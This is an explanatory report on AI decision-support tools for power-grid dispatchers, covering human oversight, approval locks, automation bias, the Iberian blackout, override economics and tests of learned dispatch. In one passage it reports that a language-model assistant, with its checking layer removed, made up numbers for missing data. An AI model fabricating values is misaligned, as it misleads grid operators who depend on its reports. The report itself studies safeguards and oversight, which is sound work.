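*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the use of GridOptions into 20 steps. The dispatcher first looks at the default strategy, with all couplers closed, and finds the hours and lines with overloads. The dispatcher opens the alternatives only after deciding that action is necessary, then compares them and inspects the loadings of the most promising one. In the last step, the dispatcher sees a drawing of the substation with the exact switching actions, in the same graphical style as the energy management system. This order has an advantage over a screen that opens with a recommendation, because the dispatcher already has a view of the problem when the proposed solutions appear.

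The tool gives its reasons as numbers. For every time step, the table lists the highest loading, how many substations need changes and how many couplers are open. A dispatcher can check a loading against another calculation. A persuasive written explanation might be easier to read, but it would be much harder to check.

The same study tested the tool in the control room with all eight of its users, all senior dispatchers. Each did 11 small tasks. Four made no mistakes, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, which gave a task-success score of 90 out of 100. The trust score was lower, at 69. The group had little experience with AI and was neutral about relying on it.

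The tool scored 92 for usability and 0 for workload, but these scores come from only three dispatchers, and the researchers had chosen two of them because they did so well on the tasks. The workload score probably reflects how calm the test was as much as how easy the tool is to use. The researchers acknowledge that the results could differ in a more stressful situation.

The test's biggest gap is that it included no poor advice. It showed that the dispatchers could find and read a strategy, but not whether they would reject a bad one. A group with strong automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could have earned the same scores. The dispatchers sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching actions. Skipping it saves time when the strategy is familiar, but could cause a dispatcher to miss a changed detail.

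### Entering the action by hand or confirming it

To carry out the chosen strategy, the dispatcher arranges the switching with colleagues in the control room, in substations or at other companies, and may give the instructions by telephone. The tool marks equipment that can't be switched remotely.

Entering an action by hand takes time and allows copying errors, such as opening the wrong coupler. It also gives the grid operator a chance to test the action in the energy management system, using live measurements, before carrying it out. The few extra minutes matter little for a plan made the evening before.

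A confirm button avoids the copying errors, but the software must then guarantee that the action it runs is the one the dispatcher saw. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* demonstrates a way to do this. When the assistant proposes an action that needs approval, software outside the language model issues a single-use token. The token is valid only for that user, session, tool and exact settings, and expires after five minutes by default. If the proposal changes, the dispatcher has to confirm it again. Confirmation is a separate step on the screen, so typing "yes" in the chat doesn't approve the action.

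### Keeping the language model away from the numbers

A language model can write a number that no solver calculated. The assistant in the same study, which uses a 46-line model of the Greek transmission grid, has a checking layer to prevent this. The language model may only choose among nine approved tools and fill in their settings. The tools do the calculations and return each result under a label, such as F3. In its answer, the language model has to write the label, which the layer replaces with the value, its unit and the time it refers to. If the language model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the text and displays a standard summary. The layer withheld 4 of 331 answers in the main test.

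*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* describes a design from the French grid operator RTE in which a language model writes the final summary. An engineer approves the plan of the study before it runs, and the software can export the work as a script for others to check. A full N-1 analysis is too long for a language model to read, so the software first filters out limit violations it classes as unimportant, but keeps the detailed results available on request. RTE has not yet published measured results.

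The Greek study tested four language models on 118 tasks, three times each, for a total of 1,416 runs. No action that required approval ran without it, but only 180 of the runs tested the approval process, and the actions were line-outage simulations and forecasts, not switching. A test script, not a human dispatcher, approved the proposals, so the study could not show whether a person would have noticed a bad one.

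In a separate set of 590 runs, the assistant completed 93.7 percent of the tasks with its main model, Mistral-Nemo. In three of the failures, the assistant was asked to simulate the loss of two lines but named only one in its proposal. The lock worked correctly in these cases, but a dispatcher who confirmed the proposal without reading it would have received the wrong simulation. In 11 others, the assistant chose the wrong tool or settings, for example retrieving solar data instead of wind data or simulating the neighbouring hour. The numbers in these answers were real results, but for a slightly different question. Each answer stated its source and time, so an attentive reader could have caught the error.

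The researchers then ran the tasks without the checking layer. In another test, they kept the layer but replaced the language model with simple rules that look for known words in the request.

| 354 runs per version | Full system | Without the checking layer | Simple rules in place of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved action | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers with all numbers supported | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
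| Success on ordinary analysis tasks | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

Without the layer, all 45 runs that required approval went ahead unapproved. This was almost guaranteed, since the layer was what held such actions back. A more informative result is that, in the 30 runs with missing data, the model made up values instead of reporting the gap. However, this version had lost several safeguards at once. When the researchers switched off only the two stages that summarise results and check the model's text, 93 percent of answers on numerical tasks still had full support.

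The simple rules never violated a restriction and completed 77.4 percent of the ordinary tasks, about 15 percentage points fewer than the language model. They may be enough for a grid operator that needs only a few fixed types of request. The checking layer took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with nearly two seconds for the language model, so leaving it out would save little time.

### Recording what happened

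After a bad switching action, an investigator needs to know what data the software received, which version was running, what options appeared on the screen, and what the checks found. The investigator also needs to know what the dispatcher chose, why, and what action followed. The Greek assistant records each tool call, blocked request, approval and answer, along with the settings and raw results. The researchers verified what had run from these records rather than from the language model's own account.

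An advisory tool's log does not show whether a dispatcher acted on its advice, because the action takes place in another system. For example, the tool might record that a dispatcher opened strategy 14 at 21:40, and the energy management system might record that a coupler opened at 08:00 the next morning. Neither record shows that the first event led to the second. The grid operator can link them by having dispatchers enter the strategy's number with the switching order. The log should also include rejected strategies, since otherwise nobody can work out how often dispatchers disagreed with the tool or whether they were right.

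Many power companies may be far from keeping such records. One expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why, though this is one person's judgement, not a survey result. Regulators have begun to look into the matter. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that New York's regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in the growing use of AI.

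### What official texts ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and detect malfunctions (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe stop (text reproduced by activemind.legal).

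An advisory tool meets the last two requirements almost automatically, since a dispatcher can close the page. Understanding the tool's limits and staying aware of automation bias are harder, because they depend on training and working conditions as well as the software. Laux and Ruschemeier find in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it.

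It is unclear whether the duty covers a tool like GridOptions. Annex III of the Act classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this entry. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and the organisation using it must have official status as a critical entity. Software that only lowers cost or improves performance does not count.

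In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because it is only one precaution among several and cannot act on its own. A forecast of grid imbalances isn't high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that a faulty one could lead to poor dispatch and affect the grid's stability. By contrast, McCann FitzGerald's list of high-risk uses includes detecting anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as load distribution.

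None of the electricity examples is a tool that recommends switching actions. GridOptions could be classed as high-risk or not, since it is an optimisation tool but its purpose is to prevent overloads. Leaving the decision to a dispatcher does not settle the question. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that under the draft, classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so a system can be high-risk even with a person involved. RTE's paper assumes that the Act requires human oversight of AI in grid studies, but the draft makes this doubtful for a tool that only supports an engineer's analysis.

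The duty does not apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to October 2026, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. McCann FitzGerald notes that high-risk systems already in use by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Technical standards are also late. By October 2026 only one of the official standards for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, so developers still lack an agreed way to show that oversight works.

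Guidance from security agencies covers a wider range of systems but is voluntary. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as breakers and power plants. The agencies ask organisations to understand the risks of AI, justify using it in these systems, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They keep people responsible for safety and advise against leaving safety decisions to language models. They also favour sending the data the AI needs out of the control network rather than giving the AI standing access to that network.

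## Making the dispatcher's override effective

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to disregard or reverse the output of a high-risk system. A dispatcher can have a reject button and still be unable to use it. An override is effective only if the dispatcher has enough time before the output takes effect, information from outside the system, the authority to act on a different judgement, and a workable alternative, and isn't penalised for overriding. If one of these conditions is missing, the others may be of little use. For example, having an hour to think doesn't help a dispatcher who has no other plant to call on.

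The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 tested most of these conditions. Investigators do not list AI among its causes, but the blackout is a well-documented case of dispatchers trying to change what was happening on the grid with ordinary tools. A dispatcher trying to correct an AI system would face the same time limits.

### How much time the Iberian blackout allowed

The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators on the findings of 49 experts, attributes the failure to a combination of factors, most of which concern reactive power.

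Half an hour before the collapse, power flows started to swing back and forth, from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Dispatchers in Spain and France stopped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, these measures also raised the voltage by leaving the lines more lightly loaded. The voltage then settled within its limits until 12:32.

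| Time | Event | Seconds since the rise began |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points | 0 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it | 57 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz | 76 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several regions | 77 to 78 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 79 |
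| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 81 |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | 84 |

The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and set off the next one. Automatic schemes cut off consumers as designed, but they were built mainly to counter falling frequency and could not stop the voltage from rising.

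Dispatchers had a remedy in shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. ENTSO-E reports that about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Dispatchers had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the swings pulled the voltage down. Reconnecting a reactor required a manual decision and manual switching, and dispatchers had no time for either.

The other remedies were slower still. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that the fastest thermal plant available needed about 90 minutes to warm up and started only minutes before the collapse. Portugal's grid operator agreed to reduce the flow of electricity between the two countries, but the reduction would have begun at 12:45 at the earliest, about 12 minutes after the collapse.

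To override the system in time, a dispatcher has to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response, agree it with others and carry it out early enough for the remedy to work. A dispatcher who noticed the voltage at 12:32:00 had 57 seconds before the first large disconnection and another 22 seconds before the peninsula began to fall out of step. To have the thermal plant ready by 12:33, a dispatcher had to order it by 11:03, an hour before the first swing.

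There had been some warning by then. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes large, fast changes in voltage between 10:30 and 11:15 that morning. On 22 April the voltage in the south-west had risen by around 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes. And on the night of 27 April, one of the two plants that the Spanish grid operator had chosen to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable, and the grid operator did not schedule a replacement. The most comfortable moment to intervene was therefore the evening before. (Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. They own power plants, so they have an interest in where the blame falls.)

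The expert panel recommends automatic control of the reactors. This doesn't require AI, since a relay can connect a reactor whenever the voltage passes a preset level. A person still sets that level, but in advance and without time pressure. Most of the override's value in fast events probably comes from such earlier decisions, and a stop button adds little when the whole sequence lasts 84 seconds.

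### What the dispatchers could see and change

More time would not have helped much without better information. According to pv magazine, the dispatchers could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the plants supplied. They also could not see most rooftop solar systems, some of which disconnected as the voltage rose. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that the grid operators' coordination calculations had shown the grid to be N-1 secure throughout the morning.

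If the grid model leaves out how plants behave when the voltage changes quickly, an AI and the contingency analysis used to check its proposals can both approve a dangerous state. A dispatcher who consults both will then feel more confident in the wrong decision. An independent check has to use different measurements or different assumptions from the AI's.

The dispatcher's information can also be out of date. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Decision-support tools typically rerun every five or ten minutes, or when something triggers them, so they can fall behind rapid switching. If a dispatcher switches something every three minutes and the tool updates every ten, the dispatcher may judge an action using a picture of the grid that leaves out the previous three actions. EPRI does not know which tools the Spanish control room had or how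 they performed.

The Spanish dispatchers also had limited authority. They could ask for a smaller flow to Portugal, but the timing depended on the Portuguese grid operator. Similarly, a dispatcher might have the right to reject an AI recommendation that involved a neighbouring grid, but would need the other control room's cooperation to replace it.

It is less clear whether a workable alternative existed. Spain has about 20 gigawatts of hydroelectric plants. Many of the large ones can start quickly and help control voltage, and some had shut down that morning in response to market prices. EPRI asks why nobody brought them back, and notes that the public reports discuss only gas plants. It doesn't rule out that the hydroelectric plants were unsuitable. A dispatcher would struggle to find this out during an emergency, so someone has to identify the alternative beforehand and confirm that it's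 available.

### Automation bias and the habit of confirming

Even dispatchers with plenty of time and good information can accept bad advice. Automation bias can lead them to carry out a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing about a problem because the system has not flagged it. A reject button does not help in the second case because there is no recommendation to reject.

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations treats this as a problem of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and warns that confirming a system's proposals can become a habit. The habit is understandable, because careful reading takes time every day and almost never changes the outcome. Suppose five dispatchers share 10,000 recommendations a year and one in a thousand is harmful. Each dispatcher receives 2,000 recommendations, of which two are harmful. A dispatcher who confirms everything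 unread will be right 1,998 times and may go six months without any sign that something is wrong.

A more accurate system can make the dispatcher's override less effective, because dispatchers get less practice at catching errors and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. This effect should be stronger in approval mode than in advisory mode, where the dispatcher enters each action by hand. Over years, dispatchers may also lose the skill to judge a proposal at all.

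Little is known about how strong automation bias is among dispatchers. The GridOptions user study included no poor advice, and in the Greek study a script approved the proposals. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed how people handle congestion and designed ways for them to share decisions with AI under different time pressures, but did not measure errors. There seems to be no experiment published since 2025 in which researchers gave working dispatchers deliberately wrong AI advice and counted how much of it the dispatchers caught.

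Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Dispatchers at a training simulator would receive a mixture of good and bad recommendations, with the bad ones rare enough to be realistic. Researchers would record how many bad recommendations they rejected and how many good ones they rejected by mistake, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. A second group would work without the AI, because dispatchers make mistakes without it too. The main difficulty is the cost of dispatchers' time. If only one recommendation in a hundred is bad, a dispatcher has to work through about 2,000 to see 20 bad ones. That probably explains why researchers tend to test usability instead.

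### Skipped batteries in Britain

Control rooms have long departed from what classical software computes, and Britain publishes some of the best data on this. The British grid operator, NESO, buys much of its balancing energy in a market where plants and batteries offer to raise or lower their output at a price. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as the control room accepting an offer when a cheaper one was available. The skip rate for batteries fell from an average of 49 percent in the first half of 2025 to 38 percent a year later, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. The rate for pumped storage, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, fell from 59 to 49 percent.

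Skips and overrides are different events, so these figures do not measure how often dispatchers overrule their software. Suppose the software recommends a gas plant at £90 per megawatt-hour while a battery offers the same energy at £70. A dispatcher who follows the recommendation skips the cheaper battery without overriding the software, while one who calls on the battery instead overrides the software and avoids the skip.

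NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, a root-cause study whose main tests ended in April 2026, examined 25 possible causes and compared more than 8,000 combinations of them. It classed a cause as strong if, for example, it changed the skip rate by more than 2 percent or accounted for more than 5 percent of the volume involved. The corresponding figures for a weak cause were below 0.5 percent and below 1 percent. These limits left some room for judgement.

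| Strength | Causes, with NESO's findings in brief |
|---|---|
| Strong | Plants and batteries held for reserve services; units positioned to respond to changes in frequency; dividing units into zones |
| Moderate | The software's own dispatch advice; the newer dispatch platform; lost data connections; wind forecast errors; spare capacity kept before the peak |
| Weak | Individual dispatchers' decisions; difficult conditions on the grid; demand forecast errors |

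The zones group plants and batteries by region or type, such as north, south, wind and battery. They can look like a human choice but mostly aren't, since NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* explains that they exist to keep the workload manageable and to suit the present software. If one zone uses an expensive plant while a cheap battery is unused in another, the result is a skip regardless of who is on shift.

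The study found only a weak link between skips and a dispatcher's total experience. The link was moderate for dispatchers with few shifts in the data, though NESO warns that this result has clear limitations. The data come from normal operation, not an experiment, so the causal claims deserve some caution. Still, the findings suggest that urging dispatchers to follow the price order more closely would have little effect, and that changing the software and rules would have more.

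In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, writes that the overall skip rate fell from 43 percent in January 2025 to 32 percent in December. Dyke credits many small changes, including the newer dispatch platform, which can send hundreds of instructions with one command. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the daily number of instructions to batteries rose by 1,347 percent. Dispatchers had probably passed over many small batteries because instructing one large plant took far less work.

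Some skips are good decisions. NESO assesses each five-minute period separately, so an action that lowers the cost of the whole day can still count as a skip. For instance, a battery on the crowded side of a full line may try to export again in each period after the control room has stopped it. A dispatcher may choose an action that is more expensive in a single period but cheaper over the whole episode. In a consultation that ended on 26 November 2026, NESO asked whether to adopt rules for these cases, such as using generation before storage or limiting how often a battery can cycle. Such rules would make a regular departure from the software part of normal procedure.

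Skips in this part of the market cost about £2.9 million a month, so NESO has good reason to reduce them. Its control room now has tools that track the skip rate in near real time and show which units to use to keep it low. These tools may well save money, but a dispatcher who skips a battery for a sound reason can also see the rate rise. NESO kept its analysis of individual dispatchers anonymous, but a grid operator that used the skip rate to assess its staff would penalise them for some skips it needs them to make.

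### Adjusted demand in California

Dispatchers in California change the software's inputs more often than they reject its results. They can add megawatts to the demand forecast before the market calculation runs. According to the California ISO market monitor's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), they do this to correct for inaccuracies in the model and to create spare capacity that can raise its output quickly.

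The adjustments are large. Between six and seven in the evening, when solar output has fallen and demand is high, they averaged about 1,400 MW in 2025 in the calculation that runs every 15 minutes and about 430 MW in the five-minute calculation that follows. The difference makes sense if the aim is to have spare capacity, because the earlier run schedules more generation than the forecast calls for and the later run, which uses a figure closer to real demand, leaves part of it unused.

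In the two-area example, demand is 600 MW, and plants A and B supply 300 MW each, which is all that the secure limit and plant B allow. If a dispatcher adds 50 MW to the forecast, the software schedules 50 MW from plant C at €90. The scheduled cost rises by €4,500 an hour, and the price of the next megawatt in the east is now €90. If real demand stays at 600 MW, the extra 50 MW serves only as insurance.

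The same thing happens on a larger scale in California, where the monitor finds that the adjustments contribute to higher prices in the 15-minute market than in the five-minute one. It also calls the size and frequency of CAISO's adjustments an outlier among the western grids that share the market. Whether the adjustments are worth the money depends on how many shortages they prevent, which a price comparison does not measure.

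The advantage of changing the input rather than rejecting the output is that the software still finds a dispatch that respects the limits of the plants and lines, which a dispatcher working by hand might not. But a single number conveys little about the dispatcher's reasons. An extra 1,400 MW could reflect concern about the solar forecast, plants that ignore instructions or a heat wave, and the software treats all three alike. An AI system later trained on these records could learn to add the megawatts without learning the reasons for adding them.

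Dispatchers can also order a particular plant to run, outside the market calculation. Such orders supplied energy equal to 0.41 percent of demand in 2025, up from 0.34 percent in 2024. Dispatchers give some of these orders for reasons other than disagreement with the software, and a count of overrides has to exclude them. When a plant ran although its price was too high for the market, the most common recorded reason was testing, largely of new plants that were not yet submitting offers.

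The load adjustments seem to be shrinking. The evening figure for 2025 was about 400 MW below the peaks of the previous two years, although the morning figure rose from about 70 MW to 770 MW. CAISO (2026) says that better market processes have reduced the adjustments and lowered costs. In the monitor's update, Hildebrandt (2026) also reports significantly fewer adjustments to a related calculation between May and July 2026 than a year earlier. That calculation is used to start extra plants when the day-ahead market has scheduled too few. As in Britain, part of the remedy was to fix the problems that people had been working around.

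The figures from both countries show that dispatchers routinely depart from computed dispatch, and that these departures often make up for something missing from the model. None of this software is AI, and the figures don't measure how often dispatchers catch a harmful recommendation. A grid operator that introduces AI should still expect frequent overrides and treat them as a sign that the system lacks information.

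### What an override is worth

Whether an override pays depends on four things: how often the system is wrong, how much harm its errors do, how many of them the dispatcher catches, and how often the dispatcher rejects good advice. For a year's recommendations:

net gain = (harmful recommendations × share caught × cost of harm) − (good recommendations × share wrongly rejected × cost of a wrong rejection)

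The following numbers are invented for illustration. A system makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and 1 percent of them, or 100, would each cause €50,000 of damage if followed. Dispatchers wrongly reject 5 percent of the 9,900 good ones, or 495, and each of these rejections costs €1,500 because the replacement is more expensive. In the last row of the table, only 0.1 percent of recommendations are harmful.

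| Harmful | Caught | Harm avoided | Cost of wrong rejections | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | €3.50m | €0.74m | €2.76m |
| 1% | 20% | €1.00m | €0.74m | €0.26m |
| 1% | about 15% | €0.74m | €0.74m | 0 |
| 0.1% | 70% | €0.35m | €0.75m | −€0.40m |

If 1 percent of recommendations are harmful, the override pays for itself once dispatchers catch about 15 percent of them. Dispatchers who confirm recommendations out of habit could fall below that rate. A dispatcher who rejected 5 percent of all recommendations at random would catch only 5 percent of the harmful ones and lose about €0.49 million a year.

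An override can look bad in the records even when it is very valuable. In the table's first row, only 70 of the dispatchers' 565 rejections are right, yet together the 565 are worth €2.76 million. A manager who saw only the share of correct rejections would tell the dispatchers to trust the system more, and would lose most of that value. The conditions therefore include the absence of a penalty, as well as more obvious ones such as time.

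The loss in the last row leaves out rare disasters, which could turn it into a gain. Suppose one harmful recommendation in a thousand would cause a blackout costing €100 million. With ten harmful recommendations a year, that is one blackout a century if nobody intervenes. The average harm rises from €50,000 to €150,000, and the loss of €0.40 million becomes a gain of about €0.30 million. This assumes that dispatchers catch disastrous errors as often as ordinary ones, which is doubtful. They might catch more of them if the errors are obvious, or fewer if the errors occur in situations that nobody in the room has seen before.

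The result therefore depends on the share of errors that dispatchers catch and the chance of a disaster, both of which are hard to know. A grid operator can measure the first in a simulator, but the second will remain a rough guess, and abolishing an override based on that guess would be unwise.

### Staffing and design

By the same calculation, an override could work better without dispatchers being more vigilant if they examined only unusual recommendations. In the case where 0.1 percent of recommendations are harmful, suppose that software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 as unusual, including eight of the ten harmful ones. If dispatchers examine only the marked ones, again catching 70 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly rejecting 5 percent of the rest, they avoid €280,000 of harm and lose about €74,000 on wrong rejections. The net gain is about €206,000, compared with a net loss of €400,000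 from checking everything. Two harmful recommendations still go through unexamined, so the marking has to be good, and dispatchers should occasionally receive an unmarked recommendation as a test.

Grid operators should staff for the busiest hour, because recommendations won't arrive evenly. If each takes five minutes to check, 10,000 a year average about 2.3 hours of work a day, which one dispatcher can fit in. But a storm that produces 24 in an hour creates two hours of checking in that hour, on top of the dispatcher's other storm work. The operator then needs a second dispatcher on call, or a rule that the system puts forward only its most urgent recommendations.

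Some kinds of dispatch are too fast for a person to check every instruction. Dyke reports over 200,000 balancing actions in Britain in June 2026, an average of nearly five a minute. At that speed, a dispatcher can only judge instructions in batches, so the screen should make a bad batch easy to recognise, for example by showing how it differs from the previous one and which instruction changes the most power. The dispatcher should also be able to remove one instruction without losing the rest, provided the software then recalculates the batch.

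Every proposal should come with a deadline for rejecting it. If the only alternative is a plant that needs 90 minutes to start, and the dispatcher needs another 15 to decide and make the calls, the dispatcher has to know by 16:15 about a problem expected at 18:00. The software can work out this time from the plants' start-up data, check that the alternative is still available, and display the time next to it.

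Dispatchers also need practice in rejecting recommendations. Trainers can put wrong recommendations into simulator sessions, tell dispatchers afterwards which ones were wrong, and record how many each group caught. EPRI points out that Europe has no common requirement for simulator training or certification of dispatchers. The expert panel on the blackout recommends regular joint drills for grid operators and power producers. These would also let dispatchers practise remedies that need another party's agreement.

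Supervisors should judge a dispatcher's decision by what the dispatcher could see at the time, and they should review acceptances as well as rejections. If they question only rejections, accepting the system's recommendation is the safer choice for the dispatcher, even when it is worse for the grid.

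## Testing reliability before the control room depends on it

Whether an override is worthwhile depends on how many of the system's recommendations are harmful, and a grid operator should find that out before dispatchers come to rely on them. A sensible order is to replay past days, simulate faults, run the system on live data without acting on its output, and then use it for a small part of live operation. Live use comes last because the earlier tests can find many errors without putting the grid at risk. Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use.

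### From past days to live use

In a replay, engineers give the system the data that the control room had on a past day, and compare its proposals with the dispatchers' decisions and a classical solver's answer. They have to use the forecasts made at the time, because a system given the actual wind will look better than it is. The developers must also have kept the test days out of training. Even then, the archive shows only what happened after the dispatchers' decisions, so if the system would have opened a coupler that stayed closed, someone has to calculate what would have happened next.

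Most days in a grid's archived data are uneventful, so engineers add simulated faults to the tests. They can disconnect each line in turn, freeze a meter's reading, delay a message or raise demand above anything on record. But a simulation contains only the behaviour its builders modelled, so an AI could pass every test and still be unprepared for a collapse like the Iberian blackout.

Shadow running means giving the system live data while nobody acts on its proposals. It exposes late messages, missing measurements and mismatched equipment names, which engineers have often removed from archived data. It also shows how often the advice would have arrived too late. But it can't show what effects the proposals would have if used, or, if dispatchers don't see them, whether dispatchers would come to trust them too much.

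Limited live use is the first test of the dispatchers and the system together. A grid operator might begin with one region, one kind of action and the daytime shift, and decide beforehand which results would end the trial. Six quiet months give little evidence of how the dispatchers and the system would perform in a storm at night. Extending the trial after the system has coped with particular conditions, such as high wind with a major line out of service, is therefore better than extending it after a fixed period.

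Most published measurements come from simulations. The size of a simulated grid is its number of buses, the points where lines, plants and consumers connect.

### How often learned dispatch breaks limits

Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, tested three neural-network methods on a 14-bus grid. They trained each method using demand levels within 10 percent of normal, then tested it on 1,000 cases in each of five conditions. The table shows the share of cases in which the predicted dispatch met every limit before any repair.

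| Condition | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Demand shifted between areas | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

DeepOPF averages 46 percent over the five conditions, but that average isn't representative of any of them. FSNet probably does better because it searches for a workable answer for each prediction, while the other two rely more on what they learned in training.

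Afrin and Ardakanian then added a repair step to all three methods. It runs a power flow with the predicted settings, combines the violations into one score, and changes the settings in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For example, if the score is 6 and each extra megawatt lowers it by 2, the repair adds 3 MW and runs the power flow again. It can repeat this up to 40 times. With the repair, all three methods met every limit in every case, in about 65 to 70 milliseconds on average, compared with 220 for a classical solver. Their solutions cost 1 to 10 percent more than the best known solution. However, the test used only one very small grid, and the repair is not guaranteed to succeed within 40 attempts.

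Results on larger grids are more mixed. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on grids of 30, 118 and 300 buses. In the simplified calculation that ignores voltage, moving the predicted dispatch to the nearest valid one removed essentially every violation on all three grids. With voltage included, the repair used a classical solver for every test case. On the 300-bus grid, it took about 1.6 seconds per case, against 0.02 seconds for the prediction alone, and failed on 108 of 1,000 cases. The test cases represented ordinary conditions, similar to the training data.

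Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on a heavily loaded version of the 118-bus grid. For one of the best neural networks, the average error in plant output rose from 0.3 to 87 percent. Only the methods that corrected their answers using the new limits kept violations low. The test was difficult for the networks because it changed the limits as well as the demand, and most of them received only the demand as input. But limits on a real grid change too, for instance when a line is out for maintenance.

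Cost is a poor guide to whether a dispatch is secure, because a dispatch can have almost the right total cost and still put power on the wrong side of a bottleneck. On the 300-bus grid, in the simplified calculation, a linear model came within 0.003 percent of the optimal cost on average but broke network limits.

The most encouraging results at scale come from Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GridSFM*. They trained one model on 54 grids, then adapted it to each of four test grids of 500 to 10,000 buses using 100 solved examples. A repair step then found a valid dispatch in all 100 test cases on each grid, at an extra cost of 0.55 to 2.04 percent. Without the adaptation, it found none on the 10,000-bus grid. A grid operator that buys such a model should therefore test it on its own grid, even if the model performs well elsewhere.

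Before repair, the adapted model's answers for the 500-bus grid exceeded line ratings by an average of 0.01 percent, but fell outside the reactive power limits by an average of 26 percent of the permitted range. The line average includes every line, and most may have no overload, so it could be this low even if one line were seriously overloaded.

The final check also has to come after the last change to the dispatch. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes how running a power flow calculation after the prediction restores the balance between production and demand but can break other limits, because the calculation makes one plant absorb the whole mismatch. If the predicted outputs fall 20 MW short and that plant has only 10 MW to spare, the balanced dispatch exceeds the plant's maximum.

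A safer use is to give the network's answer to a classical solver as a starting point. Bhan and colleagues found that this cut the solver's work by a median factor of 7.6 on a 2,000-bus model of Texas, but barely reduced it on a 6,470-bus grid. A poor prediction mostly wastes time. None of these tests required N-1 security, so a dispatch that passed could still fail the control room's contingency analysis.

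### What a worst-case guarantee covers

Testing on samples can miss the worst case. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, instead calculate an upper bound on how far a neural network can violate a limit anywhere within a range of demand. They pass the whole range through the network, layer by layer. Suppose one unit outputs 2x − 1, or zero if that is negative, and demand x is between 0.6 and 1.0 times its normal level. The output must then lie between 0.2 and 1.0. These bounds become too loose across many units, so the software splits the problem into smaller parts and bounds each separately. It then tries to prove, for example, that no violation exceeds 40 MW and, if it succeeds, tries 20 MW.

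Giraud and colleagues applied this to grids of 57 to 793 buses and also penalised the ceiling during training. The penalty lowered the worst possible violation of the plants' output limits by at least 55 percent for networks that predict the plants' settings. The worst possible voltage violation at the plants fell to zero on the 118-bus grid and to no more than 10 percent of normal voltage on the others.

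Such a guarantee limits how large a violation can be but doesn't always rule one out. It also covers only demand between 60 and 100 percent of the nominal level, so it wouldn't apply on a hot evening when demand reaches 105 percent. For these networks, it doesn't cover line flows, because a separate power flow calculation produces them afterwards. Giraud and colleagues built a second type of network that predicts every voltage, which lets the method check line flows too, but its dispatch doesn't match demand exactly. They trained and verified each network on a single grid layout, so a line outage would require a new proof.

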